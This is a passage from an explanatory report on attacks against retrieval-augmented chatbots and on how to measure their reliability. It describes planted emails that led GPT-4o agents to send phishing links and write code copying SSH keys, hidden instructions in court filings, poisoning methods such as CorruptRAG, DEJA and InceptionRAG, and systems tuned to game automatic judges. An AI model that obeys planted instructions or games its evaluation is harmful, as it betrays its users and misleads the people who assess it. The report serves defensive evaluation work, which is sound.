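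Their own results for GPT-4o don't support such a broad conclusion. The researchers tested the model as an agent that could search a mailbox, look up contacts, send email and run code. They took the mailbox from the public archive of the energy company Enron and asked ten questions, five times each. The search returned the planted email almost every time, but GPT-4o gave the answer specified in that email in only 2% to 16% of runs, depending on how the researchers had got the retriever to select the email.

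When the planted email instead contained an instruction to send a phishing link to all the user's contacts, GPT-4o sent it in 92% to 98% of runs. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model tended to avoid openly harmful text but would complete routine email tasks. The same weakness is more dangerous in an agent than in the library's chatbot, which can give a patron bad advice but can't email anyone.

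Dividing the work among several agents seemed to make the model more vulnerable to planted instructions. An email that asked for code that would copy the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, succeeded in 2% to 4% of runs with a single GPT-4o agent and in 72% to 80% with a team. Chang and colleagues argue that this happened because the agent running the code received it from another agent and never saw the email or the user's question. But they also adapted the email's wording for the team, so the division of work may not explain the whole difference. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and these percentages don't directly apply to current models.

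### Hidden instructions in court filings

Some of the best-documented real attempts come from courts. If a reader gives a model a whole court filing to summarise, an instruction in the filing reaches the model without having to be retrieved. The filing's writer can hide the instruction from people by setting it in tiny white letters on a white page. Software that extracts a file's text ignores size and colour, so the model still receives the hidden words. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) adds that optical character recognition would pick them up too. That is doubtful for pure white on white, because optical character recognition reads an image of the page.

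The US case is *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, in the Connecticut Superior Court. On July 24, 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, filed a motion with hidden text that instructed any AI system reading the document to agree with him and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling against him as an error. A second filing that day contained part of the same text. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space while working through the case on paper.

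The court ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about hidden text. He then hid more text in later filings, this time jokes and a link to a video. Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that Elliott said the original instructions were an audit of the court's AI systems. The judge didn't believe him and withdrew his right to file electronically on August 6.

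The attempt had no known effect. According to the decision quoted in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), the hidden text influenced no ruling because the judge's court doesn't use AI to read filings. The judge punished the attempt, which he compared to a private communication with the court that the other side can't see or answer. The opposing lawyers might have run the filing through their own AI tool, but none of these accounts reports that they did.

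A Brazilian labour court in Parauapebas had decided a similar case on May 12. Elias, Matias Advogados' *INSTITUTIONAL AI AND SANCTIONS* (2026) describes an instruction in white text in a statement of claim, directing AI tools to prepare a superficial defence and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. This makes sense only if the target was the opponent's software, although Bush and Gray say it was the court's own system. The court fined two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* gives that value as 842,500.87 reais, so the fine was about 84,000 reais.

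The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1497* says that Galileu, an AI tool used by Brazil's labour courts, reportedly detected the hidden text. If so, the tool processed the instruction but flagged it instead of following it. The OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) says Galileu also detected a lawyer's hidden prompt in Bahia, but that account is an AI-generated summary and so is weak evidence.

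Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that lawyers tried hidden text on several models and found that some pointed it out and others did not. None of the court cases includes evidence that a model followed the hidden instruction. But the cases became public because a person or a program noticed the text, and a successful attempt might produce only a slanted summary that nobody had reason to question.

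## How can planted documents make answers false or empty?

The forged rule that lets patrons keep DVDs for 60 days works without giving the chatbot any instructions, because the chatbot answers from the passages it finds. Someone who plants a document can choose which question to target and what result to aim for, unlike the person who forgot the old leaflet.

An attacker may want any of the results in this table. The replies are invented.

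| Result | What the patron reads | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen false answer | "You can keep a DVD for 60 days." | Nothing, unless the patron checks the rule |
| An open refusal | "I don't have enough information to answer that." | The refusal, which the library can count in its logs |
| A soft failure | "DVD loan periods have varied and sources differ, so treat any single figure with caution." | Very little, because the reply is fluent and on topic |

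A soft failure leaves out the information that the user asked for, but otherwise reads like a normal answer.

### Retrieval and influence

A planted falsehood, like a planted instruction, works only if the retriever returns it and the model then acts on it. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an older attack that tunes random text until its vector lies close to the question's. The retriever returned this text for at least 99% of the questions, but the models gave the attacker's answer to no more than 10%.

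The two conditions can also conflict. Reasons and named sources can make a text's claim more credible, but the added words may make the text less similar to the question. Repeating the question's words increases the similarity but does not make the claim more credible.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, compared attacks that make different trade-offs between getting planted texts retrieved and changing the chatbot's answer. On the MS MARCO collection, texts planted by an older method, PoisonedRAG, reached the top five retrieved results for 88% of questions but changed Llama 3 8B's answer for only 37%. ToxicRAG's more elaborate texts reached the top five for 66% and changed the answer for 62%. Assuming an attack can succeed only when a planted text is retrieved, ToxicRAG changed the answer in about 94% of the cases where its texts were retrieved, and PoisonedRAG in about 42%. These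 shares are rough because the retrieval figures also count texts planted for other questions.

### From five planted documents to one

PoisonedRAG (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that planted texts could make a RAG system give false answers chosen by the attacker. Its standard set-up planted five texts per question, enough to fill all five places in a top-five search. Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. Five planted texts could easily outnumber those supporting passages, but planting that many takes more effort and makes detection more likely.

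The CorruptRAG attack plants one text per question. The text presents the correct answer as out of date, which exploits models' tendency to favor recent information. In the paper that introduced it, the attack succeeded for 84% to 98% of questions across three datasets and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one text per question, succeeded for 48% to 83%.

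A model can't simply disregard claims of this kind, because genuine updates contain them too. When the library replaced its 7-day rule with the 14-day one, it needed the chatbot to treat the old figure as outdated.

Defences against prompt injection had almost no effect on CorruptRAG. A warning in the prompt reduced the success rate of a planted instruction from 78% to 63%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded 92% to 94% of the time. A language model used as a detector caught 95% of the planted instructions but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts. In the CorruptRAG test, it also flagged 20% of the harmless texts, twice the rate for the false ones.

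A planted text that works on one question may fail on a slightly different one. The simpler version of CorruptRAG could make a system give the wrong current century, but the system correctly answered a yes-or-no question about the same fact. The researchers therefore made a second version, in which a language model rewrites the claim as a coherent passage that can also affect related questions.

ToxicRAG expands a false update into a short story in which invented events overturn the accepted answer and invented authorities endorse the new one. It succeeded for 61% to 91% of questions on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

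However, the test collections were very small. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones, while the full collection has about 2.7 million. Nearly half of what the retriever returned was false. ToxicRAG's lead of 0 to 11 percentage points over the next-best attack is also uncertain. In a second experiment with the same model, retriever and default settings, its success rate on Natural Questions was 71% instead of 88%, and that 17-point difference is larger than any of its leads.

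### When genuine documents compete

An attack that works against one correct passage may fail against several. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and 7 defences on five standard datasets and ten enlarged versions of them, which contain extra texts that support the correct answers. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers from the top five passages.

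The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of 100 target questions for which the attacker got the intended answer, on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Original collection | Medium enlargement | Large enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62 | 11 | 3 |
| CorruptRAG, simpler version | 89 | 14 | 0 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 88 | 50 | 20 |
| Planted instruction, tuned to the retriever | 97 | 14 | 10 |

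In the original collection, the search usually found only one correct text per question, which left four places for planted texts. The extra texts took many of those places and gave the model more evidence for the right answer. The rewritten version of CorruptRAG was the attack least affected, and it still succeeded for 44% of questions on the large version of MS MARCO.

For the CorruptRAG figures in this benchmark, the researchers evidently planted several texts per question rather than one. The benchmark measures retrieval by F1, which combines the share of retrieved results that are planted with the share of planted texts that are retrieved. With one planted text and five results, F1 can't exceed 0.33, but CorruptRAG scored 0.86 and 0.95 on the original collection.

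Adding correct knowledge helped much less in the earlier one-text experiment, where it reduced PoisonedRAG's success from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from about 96% to 80%. One possible reason is that the planted text was still retrieved in that experiment, whereas the simpler version of CorruptRAG had a retrieval score of zero in the benchmark's large collection.

These results seem to favour repeating the current loan rule on many library pages, since genuine copies take up retrieval slots that a forgery would need. But staff would have to correct every copy when the rule changed, and any copy they missed would become another outdated document that the chatbot could retrieve.

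The attacks also became less effective when the system rewrote each question using the earlier dialogue, probably because the search no longer used the wording that the planted texts were written to match.

The defences varied widely in effectiveness. On the original Natural Questions collection, a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, left the rewritten CorruptRAG at 89%. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which change how the model uses the passages, reduced it to 62% and 69%. RobustRAG, which answers from passages separately and then combines the results, reduced it to 26%. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with other changes to the system, reduced it to 4%.

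Zhang, Xin and colleagues conclude that current defences don't protect robustly. That is hard to reconcile with TrustRAG's results on this collection, where no attack succeeded for more than 6% of questions. However, TrustRAG can lower accuracy. One of the 13 attacks had no effect, and in that test the system answered 99% of questions correctly without a defence but 82% with TrustRAG. The benchmark also used published attacks without revising them to get past each defence.

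### Planting a refusal

Some attackers may want a chatbot to give no answer rather than a false one. For instance, a seller might want a shopping chatbot to decline questions about a product recall. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) called this jamming in *Machine Against the RAG* and showed that a single "blocker" document could make a system refuse to answer a particular question.

They tested several ways to produce such documents. One method repeatedly queries the target system and uses its replies to improve the document, so the attacker needs no access to the model's internals. This method worked, but its documents were easy to detect. The researchers also found that existing measures of safety and trustworthiness don't capture resistance to jamming. A model that is good at refusing harmful requests can still refuse a harmless one because of a false reason in a document.

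In the benchmark, three versions of jamming succeeded for 59% to 87% of questions on the original Natural Questions collection, but for at most 5% on the medium enlargement. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which had done little against CorruptRAG, reduced jamming to 8% or less even on the original collection, presumably because a blocker contains no rival answer and the model can return to a genuine passage or its own knowledge. For a private fact such as the library's loan period, the model would have only the passage to rely on.

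A broader kind of attack tries to block every question that contains a chosen word, such as a company's name. Of three published methods, one succeeded on 99% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset, one on 35% and one on none. The researchers say they reproduced all three faithfully, so a high success rate in one laboratory may not carry over to another. The method that reached 99% assumes that the attacker knows the contents of the knowledge base and the retriever's parameters.

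### Answers without information

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term soft failure and DEJA, an attack that causes it. The paper also introduced the Answer Utility Score to measure soft failure. An LLM judge assigns the score based on whether the answer solves the problem, how specific its facts are and how much of it is useful information.

| Score | What the answer is like |
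|---|---|
| 5.0 | Solves the problem with specific facts and a definite conclusion |
| 4.0–4.9 | Answers the question, but a little wordily |
| 3.6–3.9 | Gives relevant background but lacks precision or important details |
| 2.0–3.5 | Soft failure: stays fluent and on topic but avoids the key facts |
| 1.0–1.9 | Refuses openly or reports insufficient information |

DEJA uses a language model to write and revise a planted document, and keeps the versions that lead to answers scoring closest to 3. The researchers sampled 100 questions from each of three datasets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FiQA, which contains requests for financial advice. They kept only the questions that the system had answered well without an attack, which excluded 5 to 33 questions depending on the set-up.

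The attacker planted one document per question. The system retrieved six passages instead of the usual five, so the planted document didn't push out a genuine one. Even so, soft failures, in which the model responded without giving a clear answer, made up 80% to 98% of the answers in the main experiments. Open refusals stayed below 15%.

GPT-4.1 mini both guided the search and graded the results, so the attack may have adapted to that model's way of grading. Other checks reduce this worry. Four graduate students gave similar scores to a sample of answers, and when four different models judged one set-up, their estimates of the soft-failure rate ranged from 81% to 91%.

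DEJA exploits the way developers train models to hedge when evidence is uncertain. A planted document can make the evidence look uncertain when it isn't, for example by inventing a disagreement between sources or presenting a factual question as a matter of opinion. Under Cattan and colleagues' categories, a model should respond to conflicting opinions with a neutral account of the disagreement, and DEJA makes a settled question look like one of these cases. Training a model to hedge less might weaken the attack, but it would also make the model more confident when its sources really do conflict.

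A user has little chance of noticing the attack. A library patron who reads that "sources differ" would probably just phone the library. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues argue that people will blame a vague answer on gaps in the documents, which would delay any investigation. They didn't test this on users, but it is plausible, since a chatbot with poor documents can give the same vague reply without any attack.

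Automatic checks can also miss false or empty answers. A standard refusal classifier found almost no refusals in the answers. In one example, the answer scored 2.8 instead of 5.0, although it still contained the correct place name, Bass Lake, among invented alternatives. A test that only searched for the right words would have marked it correct.

The planted documents did not look strange either. When the researchers used perplexity to tell a planted document from a genuine one, they identified the planted one 55% of the time on Natural Questions and 76% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 50% for guessing. On the financial questions, they identified it 20% of the time, because the planted documents were more fluent than the genuine ones.

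### Newer and larger models

The DEJA experiments mainly targeted Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B, which are old and small by current standards. The researchers also tested newer commercial models. The table gives the percentage of soft failures when they reused documents written to attack Llama 2 7B, and when they wrote new ones to attack the model being tested.

| Model | Documents written against Llama 2 7B | Documents written against this model |
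|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 | 94 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47 | 58 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku did best, with a soft-failure rate of 34% when the documents were written against Gemini. The results may overstate how well the attack transfers between models in general. The percentages for Llama 2 7B's documents are consistent with a test on the 91 questions that remained from FiQA, the dataset on which DEJA worked best.

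Among newer open models, Llama 3 8B was about as vulnerable as the older ones, with soft failures on 79% to 100% of questions. Qwen3 4B had soft failures less often, on 41% of questions from HotpotQA, 53% from Natural Questions and 77% from FiQA. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how today's strongest models would respond.

Attacks that cause false answers also worked better on some models than on others. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested ten models and found all of them substantially vulnerable, though Claude was much more resistant than the rest.

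More capable models can still be misled. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a false claim across passages that look harmless when read separately. In the library's case, one passage might give a false loan period for CDs, and another might state that DVDs follow the CD rule. Neither gives a false loan period for DVDs, but a model that combines them will produce one.

The attack succeeded in more than 80% of cases. In tests on models with 7 billion to about a trillion parameters, the larger models were more vulnerable. A stronger model is better at connecting the passages, even when the connection is false. The researchers' defence keeps documents apart so that the model can't combine the false claims, but it might also make it harder to answer honest questions that require several documents.

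### Planted pages on the open web

In 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on his own website that ranked him as the best hot dog eater among technology journalists, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims within 24 hours. He also published a page about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for the subject during their conversation, Google's AI Overview described two of the officers he had invented.

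Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a similar page ranking herself first, but the chatbot she targeted still named Germain. He suspects that his claim had more support by then, including a BBC article that repeated it while explaining that it was false. If so, exposing a false claim can help spread it. A system that splits pages into passages might retrieve the claim without the correction.

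Germain's topics had almost no honest pages to compete with his. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes a more systematic test that supports the same conclusion. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools that search the English-language web cited it within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no such effect.

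False pages also reach people who are asking ordinary questions. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a study in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky shopping sites, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included such a site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. Smaller brands seemed to be most affected, perhaps because fewer genuine pages mention them. These sites may have been built to deceive shoppers or ordinary search engines, so the study doesn't show how many people deliberately target chatbots.

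Some things are easier for the attacker in laboratory experiments than on the web. The researchers put the planted text straight into the knowledge base, usually know the exact question, and often use a plain vector search over a small collection. A web search engine can consider a site's reputation and remove spam. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers, although Google calls this a clarification of existing rules. A 90% success rate in the laboratory therefore doesn't mean that 90% of planted web pages would work.

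The web is easier to attack in other respects. Anyone can publish a page, and Germain did not need an automatic search or any knowledge of the retriever. He could also choose a subject nobody else had written about, while the benchmark questions all had at least some genuine evidence.

Planting documents in a private knowledge base is harder. Lu and colleagues leave open whether real systems give strangers the access their attack requires, and Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that strict checks on new documents would reduce the danger. The library's rules would be fairly safe if only staff could edit them, but its chatbot also searches patrons' comments, so any patron has the access these experiments assume.

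## How is reliability under bad input measured?

The library can measure how much harm the old leaflet does by asking its chatbot the same questions with and without the leaflet in the knowledge base. If nothing else changes, the difference between the two scores shows the leaflet's effect, apart from some random variation. *RAGSTRESS* used this kind of matched test, with the same questions for clean and damaged documents. The library should also score the search and the answer separately, because a wrong loan period may come from a missing passage or from a misread one.

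A tester can also skip the search and give the model its passages directly. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) did this in *RAG-Safety-Bench* to study whether documents make models more likely to answer harmful questions. They asked five models each question in four conditions: without documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked it, and with random harmless documents. Because they chose the documents, a poor retriever couldn't make a model look safe by missing the dangerous passage. The models gave the fewest unsafe answers with random documents, partly because they declined for lack of information. Such refusals are weak evidence of caution, so a test should record why a chatbot declined as well as whether it did.

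### Seven basic measures

This table shows results for an invented test of 200 questions. The library's documents answer 150 of them, with one relevant passage per question, and the chatbot should decline the other 50.

| Measure | Calculation | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval recall | Relevant passages in the top k ÷ all relevant passages in the knowledge base | 135 of 150, or 90% |
| Answer correctness | Correct answers ÷ answerable questions | 126 of 150, or 84% |
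| Faithfulness | Claims that the retrieved passages support ÷ all claims in the answers | 380 of 400, or 95% |
| Accuracy drop | Correctness with clean input − correctness with damaged input | 84% − 66% = 18 points |
| Missed abstention | Answers to questions that the chatbot should decline ÷ all such questions | 20 of 50, or 40% |
| Needless abstention | Refusals of answerable questions ÷ all answerable questions | 9 of 150, or 6% |
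| Attack success rate | Attack tests in which the attacker reaches the goal ÷ all attack tests | 12 of 100, or 12% |

The chatbot failed on 24 answerable questions, and the search missed 15 passages. The search may have caused fewer than 15 of the failures, because the model may have answered some of the questions whose passages were missed from what it learned in training. The tester can check by asking the failed questions again with the right passage supplied.

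The rates of missed and needless abstentions must be interpreted together, because a chatbot can avoid all missed abstentions by declining every question, or all needless ones by answering every question.

### When a faithful answer is false

Faithfulness measures whether an answer matches the retrieved passages, while correctness measures whether it matches the facts. If the retriever returns only the leaflet and the chatbot answers "7 days", the answer is faithful to the leaflet but incorrect.

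*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) deliberately produced answers that were faithful to the text the model had read but false according to the original source. One source passage gave a 48% rise in attendance at US women's professional basketball games during Caitlin Clark's first season. Selvam and Ghosh changed the figure to 35%, and GPT-5.4 repeated the altered figure. Across three models, just under half of 897 answers asserted the altered claim. An answer can also be correct without being faithful, for example if the chatbot retrieves only the film notice and gives the right loan period from memory.

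A common way to calculate faithfulness comes from Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*. A language model splits the answer into a set of short statements, S, and then finds the subset V that the passages support:

faithfulness = |V| / |S|

The framework, usually written RAGAS, has two other measures that need no reference answer. For answer relevance, a model reads only the answer and writes n questions that it might be answering. The score is their average similarity to the real question q:

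answer relevance = (1/n) · Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

Context relevance is the share of retrieved sentences that a model selects as needed for the answer. None of the three measures would flag the leaflet, because its sentence supports the answer and is on topic. Answer relevance might miss a soft failure too, since a model can still generate a question about DVD loan periods from a vague reply about them.

Es and colleagues tested the RAGAS measures on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. When comparing two candidates, RAGAS scores matched human preferences in 95% of cases for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. The faithfulness comparison was fairly easy because one of the two answers came from a model that was not given the page.

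### RGB, CRAG and current practice

*Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced RGB, a benchmark in English and Chinese that tests four abilities. The table gives ChatGPT's results in English.

| Ability | What the model receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise robustness | Useful documents mixed with related ones that lack the answer | 96% correct without noise, 76% when 80% of the documents were noise |
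| Negative rejection | Only documents that lack the answer | Declined 25% or 45% of the time, depending on the grader |
| Information integration | Documents that each hold part of the answer | 55% correct without noise |
| Counterfactual robustness | Documents with a planted error, and a warning that errors may occur | 89% correct without documents, 9% with them |

The prompt used by Chen and colleagues specified a fixed sentence for declining to answer. A program that searched for that sentence found it in 25% of the responses, while a language model that checked the same responses for any sign of refusal counted 45%. The models tested are obsolete, but the difference shows how much a result can depend on the grading.

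*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) scores right, wrong and missing answers on one scale. For each of the benchmark's 4,409 questions, a system earns 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for a useful answer with a minor error, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for a wrong one. The average score is called truthfulness. An automatic version of the scoring gives 1 point for both perfect and useful answers.

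Without retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo answered 33.5% of the questions correctly and 13.5% wrongly, for a truthfulness (correct minus wrong) of 20.0%. With up to five web pages per question, it answered 35.9% correctly and 28.2% wrongly, and truthfulness fell to 7.7%. The model answered many questions that it had declined without retrieval, and most of these additional answers were wrong. A test of accuracy alone would have shown a small improvement.

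The penalty for wrong answers determines when guessing improves a chatbot's expected score. CRAG gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of 2p − 1. Answering is therefore better than declining whenever p is above one half. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, the threshold becomes c/(1 + c), so an operator who wants answers only above 90% confidence needs a penalty of 9 points.

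CRAG also gives a request for clarification a score of 0, the same as an empty reply caused by a system error. Asking whether a patron is borrowing for a school would be an acceptable reply to an underspecified question under Peng and colleagues' criteria. A chatbot that often asks for clarification could therefore do well under those criteria but badly on CRAG.

These early designs remain in use. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) uses RGB for its controlled noise and planted errors. *ragR* (2026) describes a software package with four measures based on RAGAS: context precision and context recall for the retrieved passages, and faithfulness and answer relevance for the answer. TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, still has a RAG track, and *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) describes an entry to it.

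Many current evaluations also count nuggets, the separate facts that a good answer should contain. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) reports that scoring retrieved passages by their nuggets reliably predicts answer quality, though the prediction can be less reliable for systems that are complex or search repeatedly. Operators of such systems also need to test the final answers.

### Measuring uncertainty

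A correct answer may have been a near miss. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, measure how many other answers a model still considers plausible. They convert open questions into multiple-choice ones and record the probability that the model assigns to each option. A statistical method called conformal prediction then keeps every option c for which

1 − p(c) ≤ t

where p(c) is the option's probability. The threshold t comes from a separate set of questions, chosen so that the options kept will include the right answer at a specified rate, such as 90%. The number of options kept is the measure of uncertainty. (The benchmark also uses a second rule, which takes the options' ranking into account.)

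Suppose t is 0.8, and the library's model assigns 55% to 14 days, 30% to 7 days, 10% to 21 days and 5% to 60 days. The method keeps 14 and 7 days, so the set has two options, even though the model's first choice is correct.

The benchmark covers eight RAG methods and eight datasets. On DialFact, a fact-checking dataset, ordinary RAG raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 47% to 72% and reduced the average size of its answer set from 2.55 options to 2.05. Higher accuracy generally went with smaller answer sets.

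In the noise test in *URAG*, Nguyen and colleagues added ten irrelevant documents to each search. Accuracy and certainty mostly fell together on two datasets, and results were largely unaffected on a third, where the model already knew most of the answers. This gives little support for their conclusion that the relationship between accuracy and certainty breaks down when retrieval is noisy.

A small set doesn't prove that an answer is true. If the retriever returns only the leaflet, the model may assign nearly all the probability to 7 days. The promised rate of right answers also depends on the new questions and passages being similar to those used to set the threshold, and an attacker's documents may not be.

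### One score for answering and abstaining

An operator who has to choose between two systems may want a single number. Peng and colleagues combine correctness on answerable questions with the acceptable ratio, the share of unanswerable requests that receive an acceptable response:

joint score = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × acceptable ratio

They use weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose that an invented system A has a correctness of 0.90 and an acceptable ratio of 0.20, while system B has 0.82 and 0.75:

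A: 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.69

B: 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.799

B wins clearly, but with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, A scores 0.865 and B 0.817. A moves ahead of B when the weight on correctness passes about 0.87.

Peng and colleagues say that no weights suit every system and users should choose their own. If 5% of patrons' questions are unanswerable and every bad reply does equal harm, weights of 0.95 and 0.05 are right, because the joint score is then the share of good replies. If an invented loan period does more harm than a needless refusal, the weight on unanswerable questions should be higher. The library should fix the weights before it sees the results, and report both components next to the joint score.

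### Repeated attempts

An attack success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 150 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. An attacker who can post comments on the library's website could make 150 attempts with little effort.

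A static test runs a fixed list of attacks and estimates how often they succeed. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees the result of each attempt and revises the attack, so the attempts are not independent and the formula is only a rough guide. The 78% figure would be too high if the attacker kept reposting a comment that the system always blocks, and too low if the attacker raised p by learning from each failure. A static result therefore can't replace an adaptive one. Results from an adaptive test should include how many attempts the attacker had, what the attacker knew about the system, and how many goals the attacker reached within those limits.

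A static test in which every attack fails also doesn't rule out a low success rate. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so 300 failures in a row are compatible with the 1% success rate in the example.

### How reliable is an LLM judge?

Few organisations can pay people to grade thousands of replies, so most of these tests use an LLM judge. How often it agrees with people depends on the task. In one part of *RAG-Safety-Bench*, a judge sorted replies by whether the model had complied, refused for safety reasons or lacked the information, and it agreed with people in 85% of cases. In another part, the judge decided whether an answer matched a reference answer, and agreement on 100 examples was 95% to 96%.

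Indira Saravanan and Fraser also compared three models that specialise in detecting harmful text. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa between pairs of these models was only 0.47 to 0.66, while kappa between people and the judge that compared answers with references was at least 0.90.

Human raters sometimes disagree too. Peng and colleagues report an agreement rate of 0.83 among the three people who labelled responses as acceptable or unacceptable, about as high as the LLM judges' agreement with them. A better judge might not help much until the criteria are clearer. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), by contrast, nine people gave almost identical ratings, so any large disagreement with the two LLM judges probably came from the judges, which can score consistently and still be wrong, as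 the title suggests.

Errors in one direction are especially harmful. In *The RAT* (2026), GPT-4o mini recognised most good results but also passed many bad ones, which inflated the success rates. If a judge passes a share a of the good answers and a share b of the bad ones, and the true share of good answers is p, then

reported success = a · p + b · (1 − p)

Suppose an automatic judge accepts 95% of good answers (a = 0.95) and 30% of bad ones (b = 0.30). If 60% of a system's answers are good (p = 0.60), the judge will accept 69%. The judge's errors also shrink differences between systems, so a real improvement of 10 points appears as 6.5. *The RAT* reports that even large numbers of such automatic labels could not replace a modest number of human ones. An operator can use a hand-graded sample to estimate a and b and correct the result.

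Judges may also favour answers from their own model, a tendency called self-preference. Selvam and Ghosh had GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash grade their own and one another's answers against the original passages. For each answer that contained the planted error, they compared the verdict of the model that wrote it with the average verdict of the other two. On average, models caught errors in their own answers 0.5 percentage points less often than the other judges did, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more. Gemini caught the largest share of errors in all three models' answers, so the judges differed more in strictness than in self-preference. Together they missed about 15% of the errors in answers that asserted the altered claim without qualification.

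*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) also found no detectable self-preference after two other models re-graded 16,800 answers. Both studies checked facts, but asking a judge which of two answers is better leaves more room for bias, including a tendency to prefer the answer it reads first. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) therefore presents each pair in both orders and counts a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times.

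Labels that don match a judge's task can make the judge look less accurate than it is. Selvam and Ghosh reviewed 25 apparent false alarms, in which a judge had objected to an answer that avoided the planted error. In 22, the judge had found a different, real error. One answer, for example, linked an accounting rule to the SEC, the US financial regulator, although the source attributed it to another body. Of the other three cases, two were labelling mistakes and one was unclear. The labels recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted error, while the judges had to report any error. Only one person did the review, but the mismatch between the labels and the task is clear from the instructions.

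### Small samples, leaked answers and artificial errors

For a score p based on n questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 questions and 5 with 400. Breaking results down by category makes the samples smaller. In RGB, ChatGPT gave the right answer in 57% of the English cases where it had noticed a planted error, but that figure apparently rests on four cases out of seven. A matched test, which asks the same questions with and without the bad input, makes better use of a small sample because the tester can count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right.

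Scores can also rise because a system has been fitted to the test. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, gave a RAG system the hidden list of nuggets that an automatic judge checks for, along with the judge's prompts. The system then scored 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures. When the researchers compared one of its reports with an ordinary one, they could not agree which contained more relevant facts.

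This can happen without cheating if developers tune a system with prompts like the judge's or use a similar model to guess which facts matter. In TREC's 2025 tests, Dietz and colleagues removed sentences that failed the judge's own citation check. The automatic citation score rose from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored about the same. In a related track where people graded the citations, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The researchers recommend blind evaluation, in which developers never see the test material. CRAG's designers kept 40% of its questions private for a similar reason.

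Answer keys also contain mistakes. In March 2024, RGB's researchers revised the retrieved documents and some of the answers, according to the benchmark's code repository, *An implementation for Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

Artificial errors make controlled tests possible, but they tend to be tidier than real ones. Selvam and Ghosh rewrote every passage that stated the chosen fact, so that no passage contradicted the false version. The library's leaflet, however, may appear beside the current rule that contradicts it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their generated requests may be less complex than real ones, and that they tested single questions rather than conversations.

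### A minimal test plan for the library

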